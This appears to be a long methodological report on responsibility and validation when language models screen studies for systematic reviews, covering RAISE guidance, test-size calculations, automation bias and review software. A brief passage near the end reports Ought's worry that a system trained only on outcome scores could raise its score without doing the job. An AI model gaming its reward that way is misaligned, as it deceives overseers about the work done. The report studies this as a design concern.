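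In the falls review, the student is the obvious person to hold accountable. But the student checked only a sample of the exclusions, and would have missed this trial about 94% of the time even with perfect judgement. If the article states that "a human reviewer verified the exclusions", readers will assume that the reviewer could have caught the mistake. It would be more honest to report the sample size and the chance of missing an error of this kind. Having the student read all 8,915 exclusions would not fully solve the problem, since people tend to defer to a model's decisions.

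The joint statement could put the lead author in the same position, because it makes authors "ultimately responsible" for tools whose workings companies may keep secret. Whether that is fair depends on how much the lead author controlled. An author who picked the tool, decided how much to check and could have postponed publication had much more power to prevent the mistake than one whose employer had bought the tool and promised the review within six days. In the second case the employer should share the responsibility, but the joint statement does not mention employers or funders who impose a tool or a deadline.

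### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* in response to a debate about weapons, but meant their account to apply more widely. They argue that people can remain in control of an autonomous system without approving each action, as long as the system meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The falls team left out care homes because staff supervise residents and already work to prevent falls. Tenants of sheltered housing mostly look after themselves, so this reason does not apply to them. The model apparently reacted to a word associated with care rather than to the team's reason. The methodologist could have tested for this by changing one detail in an abstract.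 The model should exclude the trial if the tenants have round-the-clock nursing and keep it if they live independently. If it gives the same answer both times, it is not tracking the team's reason.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and can recognise their own responsibility for its effects. The same person must have both the knowledge and the responsibility. In the falls review, these may have been split between two people. The lead author had accepted responsibility by signing the article but did not know where the model was weak. An engineer at the company might have known, but had never heard of the review. Control therefore failed the tracing condition, even though every author had signed.

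The joint statement's requests to developers therefore matter for accountability as well as openness. If the company publishes what it knows about the model's weaknesses, the lead author can understand the risk they are responsible for. Otherwise, the author is still accountable for a mistake, even though they may have had no way to understand the risk.

### The comparison with statistical software

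A common-sense reply to Matthias is that researchers have long been responsible for calculations they did not do themselves. The statistician who pools the falls trials does not calculate the weights by hand, but no journal would accept "the software did it" as an excuse for a wrong result. Authors are responsible for choosing a suitable method and checking that it works. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) applies this idea to AI at JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals. Leung advises authors to disclose AI tools as rigorously as any other research instrument, and insists that using them does not transfer responsibility.

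The comparison works because statistical methods are public. Anyone who doubts the pooled estimate can put the same numbers into another program and should get the same answer. A proprietary screening tool does not allow this check. But people can rely on something without knowing how it works if good tests show what it does, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism is uncertain. Secrecy about how a tool works is therefore less serious than secrecy about its test results.

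If a tool's test results are missing, a team can't easily produce its own. Suppose the methodologist wants to show that the tool finds at least 95% of eligible studies. A tool that finds exactly 95% would still get 59 out of 59 right about 5% of the time, so a convincing test needs at least 59 eligible studies, even if the tool misses none. If one record in every 100 is eligible, the team would have to read about 5,900 of its 10,000 records to find that many, which is more than half of the screening. Most teams will therefore have to rely partly on evaluations by others, and it is fair to hold them accountable for that choice only if the evaluations are public and cover reviews like theirs.

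A model that gives different answers from one run to the next creates a separate problem. If the lead author reruns the prompt after the investigator's letter, the model may keep the trial, and the rerun would not show that the model had ever excluded it. To explain what happened, the team needs to have saved the original output. With a standard meta-analysis program, it would not need the saved output as long as the data survive. The team can still validate a model whose answers vary by repeating its test several times and measuring how often the decisions change.

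The comparison is weakest when a company changes the model without telling anyone. If the methodologist tests the tool in March and the team screens in June, the March results may describe a model that no longer exists. The version number that authors must report is useful only if the company updates it whenever the model changes. A company should answer for the effects of an unannounced change, since only it could have known about the change. But the authors also chose a tool that someone else could change during their review. They could have used an open-weight model and kept its files, or repeated the test on the day they screened.

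### When people do the screening

Responsibility is spread across several people in manual reviews too. If two students had screened the records and both had mistaken sheltered housing for a care home, the lead author would still have had to answer for their decision. The article might name the students only in the acknowledgements, since authorship requires taking responsibility for the work as well as contributing to it.

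The model's log at least makes the mistake easier to trace than if a student had recorded no reason. The logged reason may not be what led to the model's decision, but people's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable.

A student who is unsure about sheltered housing can ask the lead author, whose answer will settle every similar record. After a mistake, a student can also explain the decision, feel responsible for it and be more careful next time. A model can flag a doubtful record if its instructions allow, but it has no stake in the result and no duty to explain its decisions. When software replaces the students, their accountability passes to the authors and the developer.

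### What to do and how to do it

Flemyng said in Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that the joint statement sets "a clear, shared standard". But Farhad Shokraneh, a systematic review specialist at the universities of Oxford and Bristol, told The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it".

The falls team would have had good reason to complain. They had to show that the tool would not undermine their conclusions, but the joint statement specified no minimum number of test records, acceptable error rate or sample size for checking exclusions. Without such figures, they could not know in advance whether they had done enough, and after the mistake a critic could easily say that they had not.

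The organisations have since added some detail. Cochrane reported in September 2026 that RAISE now includes guidance on acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. Cochrane's AI group has also worked on best practice for when to stop screening a ranked list, and has worked with its rapid-review specialists to publish a position on AI in rapid reviews. Methodologists are updating part of PRISMA, the reporting guideline that most systematic reviews follow, to cover AI tools. In October, Cochrane presented a framework for the responsible handover of tools from developers to reviewers.

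There are reasons to keep the guidance general. A fixed error rate would go out of date as tools improve, and some mistakes that are acceptable in a quick overview for a planning meeting are unacceptable in a guideline. A team might also meet a numerical target without thinking about what its test left out. The falls team tested 500 records, but a smaller test with a few well-chosen abstracts about sheltered housing would have been more useful.

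Even so, Cochrane has long given human screeners specific rules, such as requiring two people to agree to include a study. It could set similar defaults for tools and let authors depart from them if they explain why. With such defaults, the lead author would have known how much checking a review for a guideline needs, and the trial's investigator could have compared what the team did with what it should have done.

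## Deciding whether to hand a review task to a tool

The falls team had to justify its tool without knowing how much evidence would be enough. RAISE, the guidance behind the joint statement, gives review teams a procedure for examining a tool before they use it but sets no threshold for accepting it.

### The three RAISE papers

Researchers from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an international group on review automation started RAISE, and more than 30 authors from evidence synthesis organisations around the world later joined them. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* reports that the group began with an online survey that drew 164 responses. The group posted a single paper in September 2024, expanded it to three in mid-2025 and has revised them since. The current edition is RAISE 2026.

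The first paper makes recommendations for several roles, including review authors, methodologists and tool developers. In *GUEST*, a similar set of guidelines for software engineering, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) put the number of these roles at eight. The second paper covers building and evaluating tools. Its advice also matters to teams that write their own prompts, a point discussed in Cochrane's November 2026 webinar, *Building and evaluating AI tools*. For example, a team should develop a prompt on one set of records and test it on another.

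The third paper is about selecting and using tools. It contains the "responsible handover framework", a list of questions for reviewers who are about to take over a tool from its developer.

### Five sets of questions

*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by RAISE co-authors Flemyng and Lenkewitz, illustrates the framework with a living review, which is updated as new studies appear. The review covers public health measures against the health effects of climate change, and a government will use it to set national policy. The team is short of time and wants an LLM to screen titles and abstracts. If the tool performs well enough, it could make the screening decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise it would only make suggestions.

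The team first checks that the developer intended the tool for this task and kind of review, that the planned human oversight is appropriate, and that someone will record the model version and prompts. A classifier that recognises randomised trials would not suit a review of heat-warning systems, because few of these systems have been tested in randomised trials.

The team also needs to know where the tool's training and testing data came from, whether they resemble the team's records, and whether they lack certain languages, regions or methods. The test data must be separate from the training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain why by comparing two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% honestly. This separation is hard to check for LLMs because their developers rarely disclose the training data, which may include the published reviews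 used as tests. Kitchenham and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 papers that evaluated LLMs for study selection. Of those that tested LLMs on published reviews, only one reported choosing reviews that the model could not have seen.

The third set of questions is about validation and performance. Reviewers look for a published evaluation that is detailed enough to repeat, uses suitable measures and has results that meet their own threshold. They also ask whether performance could change, which is especially important in a living review because it may outlast several versions of a model. A general handover framework from Sense about Science (2025), a British charity, has similar headings and also includes the practical questions of who will fix the tool if its performance drops and how users will go back to their old method if nobody can.

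To assess usability and team capability, the team considers its own skills, the training and support available, and the cost. An accurate tool can still fail on these grounds. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng accepts that a team may drop a tool that still makes its work harder after the standard introduction.

The last set covers transparency and terms of use, including copyright, data protection and the developer's conflicts of interest. Some companies train their models on what users upload. Flemyng counts terms that allow this without an opt-out as a reason to refuse a tool.

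The answers lead to one of three decisions:

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Strong evidence supports this use, the team understands the risks, and the limitations are manageable |
| Proceed with mitigations | The tool is promising, but the evidence has gaps or the risks need active monitoring |
| Do not proceed | Nobody has validated the tool for this use, the evidence is weak, the developer discloses too little, or the team cannot reduce the risks enough |

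A team can stop at any point. Flemyng's other reasons to stop include an unresponsive developer, outputs that nobody can audit, and performance claims that come only from the developer's own studies. The last reason, applied strictly, would rule out otto-SR. But Flemyng reports that some developers published more information after Cochrane asked for it.

Flemyng writes that, for now, RAISE recommends proceeding with mitigations for every LLM-based tool, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well. The climate team's tool therefore can't get a plain "proceed", however good its published results are. The mitigation is either to check the tool's outputs or to test it within the review.

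Flemyng also holds that a team that has assessed, justified and reported its tool has met the requirement for human oversight. This is weak oversight, and the real protection comes from the checking and testing, because a team could document its choice carefully without ever looking at a single exclusion.

### Validation and verification

Validation means measuring whether a tool performs well enough for a task before relying on it. Verification means checking whether particular outputs are correct. If an LLM drafts the background section of a protocol, the lead author can verify it by reading it. But if a tool excludes 8,915 records, verifying every exclusion would mean reading them all, which would cancel the work saved. So the team validates the tool on a sample and accepts most of its decisions without reading the records.

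Flemyng and Lenkewitz assign screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment to validation. They assign question formulation, drafting and the translation of searches between databases to verification. Data extraction could also be assigned to verification, because a person can check each number against the article and still save time. But verification depends on the person's attention, which the experiments on automation bias suggest is unreliable.

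In March 2026, Cochrane directed its authors to new guidance from the third RAISE paper, which sorts uses of AI into five categories. Flemyng explains what authors must disclose for each.

| Category | What the team must do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Allow for limitations and biases | The use, with a brief justification |
| Human verification required | Usually read the entire output and correct it | How people checked it, and why the use is justified |
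| Requires validation within the review | Show that performance is adequate in this review, for example comparable to people's | The validation methods and the justification, in full |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Rework the output extensively, or use it only in addition to established methods | The validation methods and the justification, in full |
| Not acceptable for use | Avoid it | Nothing, since the team does not use it |

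The next table shows how this works at each stage. The first three rows come from Cochrane's extract of the guidance. The rest follow Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide to the April 2026 version of RAISE. Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, warns that its summary is incomplete and reflects only its own interpretation.

| Stage | Use of AI | Position |
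|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | An LLM suggests questions or drafts text | Human verification required |
| First look at the literature | Software groups papers by topic, or an AI agent searches | Acceptable, but agents must not do the formal search |
| Search terms | Software counts keywords in search results | Acceptable alongside other methods |
| Formal search | AI search tools | Only as a supplement to a traditional search |
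| Screening | Classifiers or LLMs | Requires validation within the review |
| Data extraction | LLMs | People review the output, and the team tests the tool on its own subject |
| Risk of bias | LLMs | A supplement to human assessment, validated within the review |
| Qualitative synthesis | An LLM suggests codes for passages of text | People check every suggestion and do the synthesis |
| Meta-analysis | An LLM combines results across studies | Not acceptable |
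| Report | An LLM summarises single items or translates | Suitable, but people must interpret the results |

The position on search is consistent with the tools' median recall of 17%. The ban on combining results has a different basis, which Thomas and Hair put as "summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge, synthesis requires deciding whether the studies can validly be combined and how robust the result is, and an LLM does neither when it summarises text. An LLM may still write the code for a meta-analysis if the reviewer knows enough statistics to check it. Ordinary software then does the calculation, and anyone can repeat it.

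Kitchenham and colleagues are stricter about risk of bias, and want reviewers in software engineering to use generative AI only to check human assessments. Their field has no agreed instrument for assessing its many kinds of study, so nobody can measure consistently how well a model performs. The climate team may have a similar problem if its studies range from trials to surveys and modelling.

### How large a local test must be

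The minimum of 59 eligible studies worked out earlier comes from a general formula. If a tool misses a share p of eligible studies, the chance that it finds all n of those in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound depends on the number of eligible studies in the sample, however many ineligible records surround them. In the review with 10,000 records, of which 1% are eligible, a perfect score would mean this:

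| Records in the sample | Eligible studies among them | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Reading saved in the whole review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 5 | 45% | 85% |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 26% | 80% |
| 3,000 | about 30 | 10% | 62% |
| 6,000 | about 60 | 5% | 36% |

The last column assumes that one person reads the sample and then the roughly 11% of remaining records that the tool keeps. The falls team tested its prompt on 500 records, but even a perfect score on that test would not have ruled out that the tool misses nearly half of all eligible studies.

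Getting the bound down to 5% takes 100 hours of reading at a minute per record, which leaves a saving of about 59 hours out of 167. Having a second person label the sample, so that the test has a reliable standard, adds another 100 hours. The team would then spend more time than one person would need to read everything, but about 38% less than two people would need to screen all the records.

A good tool can also fail the test, because one that finds 98% of eligible studies has only a 30% chance of finding all 60. If the team allows one miss, it needs about 93 eligible studies to get the same bound, which means reading 9,300 of its 10,000 records.

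The team can use a smaller sample if it only wants to protect this one review, because people have already found the eligible studies in the records they read. Suppose there are 100 eligible studies and the tool would miss six of them. A random sample containing 39 of the 100 would include none of those six less than 5% of the time. If the tool misses nothing in a sample of about 3,900 records, the team can therefore rule out more than five misses in the whole review with 95% confidence, and it still saves 54% of the reading. These figures are less certain in practice because the team has to estimate the total of 100 from the sample.

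Local testing takes up a smaller share of the work when the search is large or eligible studies are common. In a search of 100,000 records, a sample of 6,000 is 6% of the total, and the tool still saves 84% of the reading. If one record in ten is eligible, a sample of 600 is enough.

In slides published by EbM-Netzwerk (2025), a German network for evidence-based medicine, James Thomas describes using GPT-4o to map research on AI and equity. The model included 11,467 of 36,546 records, or 31%. The work took a few days and cost about £100, whereas people would have needed an estimated 50 days or more. The slides report a sensitivity of 100%, which is convincing only if the test included enough eligible records. A tool that finds all the eligible records in a test could still miss up to 45% of them in the full set if the test contained 5, but only up to 1% if it contained 300 (one-sided 95%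 confidence bounds). If 31% of the records in this project really were eligible, a random sample of fewer than 200 would contain about 60 eligible ones.

### Reducing the cost

The team behind a living review can test a tool without new screening, because people have already screened the review's first version. Suppose the climate team found 120 eligible studies in that screening. It could use 40 to write its prompt and test the prompt on the other 80. If the tool found all 80, the 95% upper bound on the share of eligible studies it misses would be 3.7%.

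If the first version of a review is public, the model's training data may contain its list of included studies. Newer studies may also use different measures or terms. Studies published after the model's training ended can't be in that data, but they arrive slowly. If each monthly update brings 500 records and five eligible studies, the team needs a year to collect 60 eligible studies, and by then the company that provides the model may have replaced it.

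Teams could pool their results. If six teams each test the same tool on ten eligible studies and it misses none, they have a combined test of 60 studies. The 5% bound then applies to the six reviews as a group. Each review's own ten studies still give a bound of 26%, so the pooled figure helps only if the reviews are similar. Thomas and Hair want evaluations to add to a shared body of evidence, and Kitchenham and colleagues want teams to treat each new review as a case study of the tool they use. Researchers call such a test a study within a review, and Cochrane's CESAR project is a large example.

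A tool's average performance can also hide weaknesses within a single review. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, warn that a tool with good overall results may do badly on studies that use another discipline's vocabulary, or on reports with short abstracts. The climate review probably includes both, since meteorologists and government agencies also write about heat deaths. If 6 of the 60 eligible studies in the test were agency reports, finding all 6 would still leave an upper bound of 39% on the share of such reports the tool misses. Hollands and colleagues suggest testing on varied records and running extra targeted searches when an important type of study seems scarce.

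For the climate team, the sensible decision is to proceed with mitigations. During the first year, people screen every update without seeing the model's answers, and the model acts as an additional screener. The team gives up most of the hoped-for saving that year, but it catches some human errors and tests the model on new records. If the results are good, the team can then let the model exclude records on its own, while still checking samples and repeating the test whenever the model changes.

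### What counts as good enough

A team can use the calculations to work out how sure it can be that a tool misses fewer than 5% of eligible studies, but they don't establish that 5% is the right limit. Flemyng writes that the field hasn't agreed on how well a tool should perform or how confident users should be in that performance. In 2025 Cochrane noted that people commonly ask what level of correctness to aim for, and often wrongly assume that human reviewers are fully accurate.

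One way to decide how well a tool must perform is to survey people with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI, as Flemyng (2025) did in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. Cochrane used the results to help set the performance limits in CESAR. Gartlehner explains that three-quarters of respondents would expect a tool to exceed the lower limit. The higher limit would satisfy three-quarters of them, and a tool must have a plausible chance of reaching it. The limits for sensitivity in data extraction changed from 90% and 98% in April 2026 to 92% and 97% by June. A survey of what people will accept can't show which error rate would leave a review's conclusions reliable.

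Another approach is to require a tool to do as well as people, which is the example RAISE gives for validation within a review. The result then depends on whether the tool is compared with a single screener or a pair. In the 2020 trial, single screeners found 87% of relevant studies and pairs found 97%, so a tool with 92% sensitivity would meet the standard set by single screeners but not the one set by pairs.

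The best argument for tying the limit to harm is that missed studies matter most in small reviews of varied evidence, as the examples from Bishop and colleagues suggested. A tool with 95% sensitivity has a 40% chance of missing at least one study in a review of ten varied studies, and that study may be the only one of its kind. To keep the chance of missing any of the ten below 5%, the tool would need a sensitivity of about 99.5%. Proving that would take a test with nearly 600 eligible studies, which no team reviewing ten studies could run itself. A small review with serious consequences should therefore have people read every record unless there is very strong outside evidence of the tool's sensitivity.

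The decision also depends on how the result will be used. Hollands and colleagues use LLMs to make quick maps of the literature, which help researchers and government officials agree on a question for a later review. They suggest comparing the model with people on a benchmark of, for example, more than 100 records. If 1% of records were eligible, such a benchmark might contain only one eligible study, though broad maps usually include far more. They accept a map of unproven accuracy as an aid to early discussion, but not as the basis for deciding where to fund new research, because an apparent gap in the literature might only reflect studies the tool missed.

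The main difficulty is that a team must choose its limit before it knows which studies the tool will miss. CESAR's researchers will classify errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion, but they must find the errors first. A team in a hurry may also persuade itself that errors would do little harm. A fixed number is easier for a journal to enforce and harder for a team to argue around. These are good reasons to have a default limit, with stricter ones for reviews that inform guidelines or contain few studies. Flemyng advises teams to set their thresholds in advance. If the climate team puts its threshold in the protocol, it can't lower the threshold after seeing how the tool performed.

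### What goes in the protocol and the report

Cochrane's template for the protocol starts with the tool's name, version, developer, purpose and dates of use, along with any customisation. The authors then justify the tool by describing

- how people will review or override its outputs,
- why it is sound and won't undermine the conclusions,
- how they or others have validated it for this kind of review.

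They finish with its known limitations, biases and ethical concerns. The published review reports what actually happened.

According to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026), reviews of interventions submitted since 5 January 2026 must have a section disclosing the use of AI, and the rule has covered other types of review since 4 May.

A team can fill in every field and still tell readers little. Covidence offers users a sample statement that cites an independent evaluation and reports a manual check of a random sample of excluded records, with a blank for the number of records. The falls team could truthfully have entered 500 and reported no mistakes, which would have sounded reassuring.

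The student found no eligible studies in a sample of 500 from the tool's 8,915 exclusions, but the tool could still plausibly have missed up to about 51. It had kept 95 eligible studies, so its sensitivity could have been as low as 65%. To rule out more than five missed studies, the student would have had to read about 3,500 exclusions and find no eligible ones. If authors report the upper bound on missed studies next to the sample size, readers can see how many the tool could have missed.

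## Workflows and interfaces that keep researchers in control

People catch more of a model's errors, and can do more about them, if the team organizes the work well from the start. A team can honestly report how little it checked, but by then the review is finished.

Early plans for automation contained little about keeping researchers in control. In October 2015, 24 people, including librarians, software engineers and statisticians, met in Vienna and founded the International Collaboration for the Automation of Systematic Reviews. *Making progress with the automation of systematic reviews* (Beller, Clark and colleagues, 2018) lists the group's eight principles, the Vienna principles mentioned earlier. They allow automation for every task and call for better methods, continuous improvement, high standards, tools that teams can combine freely, cooperation between specialists, shared code and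 data, and evaluations that others can repeat.

Some of these principles help researchers keep control. For example, each tool should produce a clear output after each step, so that a team can switch to another tool. But the principles do not specify which decisions people should make. Beller and colleagues also acknowledged two technical gaps. Reviewers often need to inspect and change one tool's results before passing them to the next, and they need an audit trail of the tools used and changes made.

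### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

A screener who sees the model's classification first tends to agree with it. The simplest remedy is to hide the classification until the screener has made a decision. This adds no reading if a person reads every record anyway, but screeners can no longer save time by relying on a glance at the classification. Teams may not need special software for this. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, the model's probability appears only if the team has already run the model, so a team can screen first and run the model afterwards.

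Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this remedy and two others in *To Trust or to Think*. They call such designs cognitive forcing functions because the designs push people to think before accepting advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient three times out of four. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

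| Version | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing designs undid just under half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions, with no clear difference between them. They hardly changed overall accuracy, so people probably did slightly worse on the questions the AI got right. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they best resisted its mistakes.

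*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar when it varied how a model presented its advice. The format changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Following the advice less often could still help in screening. A person who overrules more of the model's exclusions, both right and wrong, sends some ineligible articles to full-text reading but also keeps eligible ones that the model would have excluded.

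The order in which experts see an AI's findings and record their own also affects their judgments. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. But they rarely changed a finding when the AI disagreed. A screening team should therefore give disagreements with the AI to someone other than the first screener.

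*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 doctors, gives less support for forming a judgement before consulting AI. Doctors who consulted a version of GPT-4 before forming their own opinion of a case scored 85%, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the group that consulted it second. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it did little harm on average. The trial also found signs that the model's supposedly independent analysis followed the doctor's answer when the model had access to that answer. A model that acts as second screener should therefore not receive the first screener's decisions.

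People may not notice that the order in which they read information affects their opinions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real customer reviews of products, along with AI summaries that were either positive or negative. Whichever came first anchored people's opinions, and only the customer reviews could shift an opinion they had already formed. Participants often underestimated the summaries' influence, so a team can't rely on asking its screeners whether a tool sways them.

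Requiring people to answer questions about the advice has weaker support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people on writing tasks in which an AI supplied a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer errors than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but not clearly fewer than people who were asked no questions. Asking both kinds of question did not help. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions.

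Having people screen each record before they see the model's decision helps even if it doesn't make them better critics of the model, because the team gets two separate decisions on each record. In the earlier example, this cut the share of eligible studies missed from 4% to about 1%.

### Reasons for each criterion, with the passage behind them

If a tool returns only "exclude", the reviewer has to check that decision against the whole article. If it answers each criterion separately and quotes the text it used, the reviewer can compare each answer with its quote in seconds. In the falls review, anyone who opened the record would have seen the mistake, because the answer "participants live in a care facility" would have appeared beside a sentence about tenants renting their own flats.

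Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025), in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, apply this to full texts. They built their system for a review of computer models of chronic disease, with criteria for population, intervention, outcome and study approach. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts each article into overlapping passages of three to five sentences.
2. For each criterion, it measures how close a passage is in meaning to the team's inclusion rule, then subtracts how close it is to the exclusion rule.
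3. Fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, turns the result into a degree of support from 0 to 1. Its rules also consider whether the passage fits one criterion clearly better than the others.
4. GPT-4.1 mini reads the strongest passages and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" for the criterion, with a confidence score and a short explanation. A "no" can reduce the passage's weight but does not exclude the article by itself.
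5. The software combines the passages into one score per criterion. Two passages with support of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, give 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

The last step can exaggerate weak evidence. Thirty passages with support of only 0.1 each would give a score of 0.96. The system can reduce this by counting only the strongest passages.

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested the system on 16 articles, all eligible. It correctly judged the population criterion to be met in 13 articles, intervention and outcome in 14 each, and study approach in 12. But it found all four criteria met in only 8 articles, so a team that required all four would have lost half of its eligible studies. Two simpler methods found all four met in only 4 and 2 articles. The test included no ineligible articles, so software that accepted every article would have had a perfect score.

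In a pilot with three expert reviewers, the average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one. Nobody can read a full article in a minute, so the reviewers must have relied mainly on the highlighted passages. They could quickly reject a bad highlight but were unlikely to find a decisive sentence that the software had missed. The time saving therefore depends on how well the software finds passages, and the 16-article test suggests it often misses some. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar also acknowledge that the explanations may anchor reviewers.

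### ReviewPilot

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers more of the review, from search to data extraction. The researcher sets the criteria by chatting with the system or editing them directly. An LLM then writes detailed screening guidance, such as how to treat borderline topics, and the researcher must confirm it before screening starts.

The system assigns each record one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and removes only those with one of the two "exclude" labels. Uncertain records, and any on which the model fails to respond, go on to full-text review. This addresses errors that arise when a model must answer yes or no about an abstract that doesn't contain the answer, but it leaves more full texts to read. It also can't catch errors the model makes confidently, which may have happened with the falls trial.

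ReviewPilot also checks whether the rule and quotation behind each exclusion exist. If it can't find them, it flags the record for a person but leaves it excluded. A busy team that ignores the flags would lose those records, so it would be safer to keep flagged records until someone has looked at them.

The two systems give researchers different things to inspect and change:

| | Auditable pipeline | ReviewPilot |
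|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Researchers can reword the rules without changing the code | Researchers edit the criteria and guidance, then confirm them |
| Screening decisions | Passages, scores and an explanation for each criterion | One reason, a quotation and one of five labels; researchers can override the decision |
| Extracted data | Not covered | Value, quotation and page; researchers can correct the value |
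| History | A log of passages, scores and explanations | Original decisions, corrections and confirmed settings |
| Repeating the work | Stored results make repeat runs cheap | The system marks later results as outdated until someone reruns them |

When decisions are logged and reversible, a team can find out why a study was excluded and restore it. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, asks teams to document every human override. In ReviewPilot, a researcher who overrides a decision must select a rule and give a reason. This produces a useful record, but it makes overriding a decision more work than accepting it. People in the emissions experiment missed more errors when rejecting a figure took extra work. A tool could avoid this problem by letting reviewers reinstate a record with one click and explain later.

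Reruns address a different problem, in which a team changes a criterion halfway through a review and so applies different rules to different papers. ReviewPilot lets researchers try new settings on one to five papers before a full run. Researchers can spot a badly worded instruction with so few papers, but they need far more to measure sensitivity.

A larger pilot can mislead too if the team uses the wrong measure. In the protocol for *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, two people screen batches of 300 records, and the team revises the prompt until the model's decisions match theirs on at least 98% of records. When few records are eligible, a model could reach that threshold by excluding everything. Teams also need to repeat the test when new records arrive. Homiar and colleagues used their finished prompts on two later updates of their review. The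 prompts kept every study that the review eventually included, but their sensitivity for records that people had passed at the first stage ranged from 58% to 100%.

Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot's screening on 5,614 records about four infectious diseases. Experts had kept 854 of these for full-text reading. On each of three models, ReviewPilot had better overall scores than a single plain prompt and a rival system, AgentSLR. Those scores average the results for eligible and ineligible records, so they hide sensitivity, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. But sensitivity follows from other figures in the paper. If k is the share of records kept, p the share that experts kept and r the average of sensitivity and specificity:

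sensitivity = k + (1 − p)(2r − 1)

For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, this gives 0.274 + 0.848 × 0.722, or about 89%. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Model | ReviewPilot | AgentSLR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 89% found, 27% kept | 90% found, 33% kept | 91% found, 35% kept |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% found, 26% kept | 91% found, 33% kept | 95% found, 45% kept |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% found, 29% kept | 96% found, 42% kept | 97% found, 54% kept |

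ReviewPilot therefore saved the most reading but missed the most records that experts had wanted to keep. Some of those records may have turned out to be ineligible when read in full, so a real review could lose fewer relevant records. But Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot using scores from these same records, so it may do worse on new ones.

For data extraction, ReviewPilot gave a completely correct answer with a real quotation in 70% to 71% of cases, compared with 53% to 56% for the single prompt. The system labels a value "verified" if it finds the quotation in the article. That label could mislead a hurried reviewer, because a real quotation may not support the value beside it.

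Xue and colleagues also ran two full reviews of research on LLMs, one in biomedicine and one in human-computer interaction. They inspected 22 screening decisions in each and reinstated four excluded records in the first and three in the second. They also corrected three extracted values in each. They chose what to inspect partly based on what the system had flagged, so these numbers show that a researcher using the controls found mistakes, but not how many remained. Nobody has yet measured how much time this checking takes or whether it improves the finished review.

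### Process supervision and Elicit

The idea of opening each step to inspection has a longer history in AI safety research. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, the research lab that created Elicit, distinguishes two ways to supervise a system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the system until its final results score well, or supervise its process, building it from steps that people understand and judging whether each step is sensible. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces process supervision mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

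Ought's main example was a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system could clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each study was a randomised trial with participants similar to that person and an acceptable risk of bias. It would then combine the studies that passed or, if none did, relax the question and start again. The person asking can't check the final answer against a known result, so they have to rely on the steps. Ought also feared that a system trained only to score well would eventually find ways to raise its score without doing the job.

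The best-known later test, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, found that a model trained on feedback about each step judged mathematical solutions more reliably than one trained on feedback about final answers. OpenAI said it did not know how far this would apply outside mathematics. The test also examined how developers train a model, whereas a review team supervises a finished tool and can inspect only the steps the tool displays.

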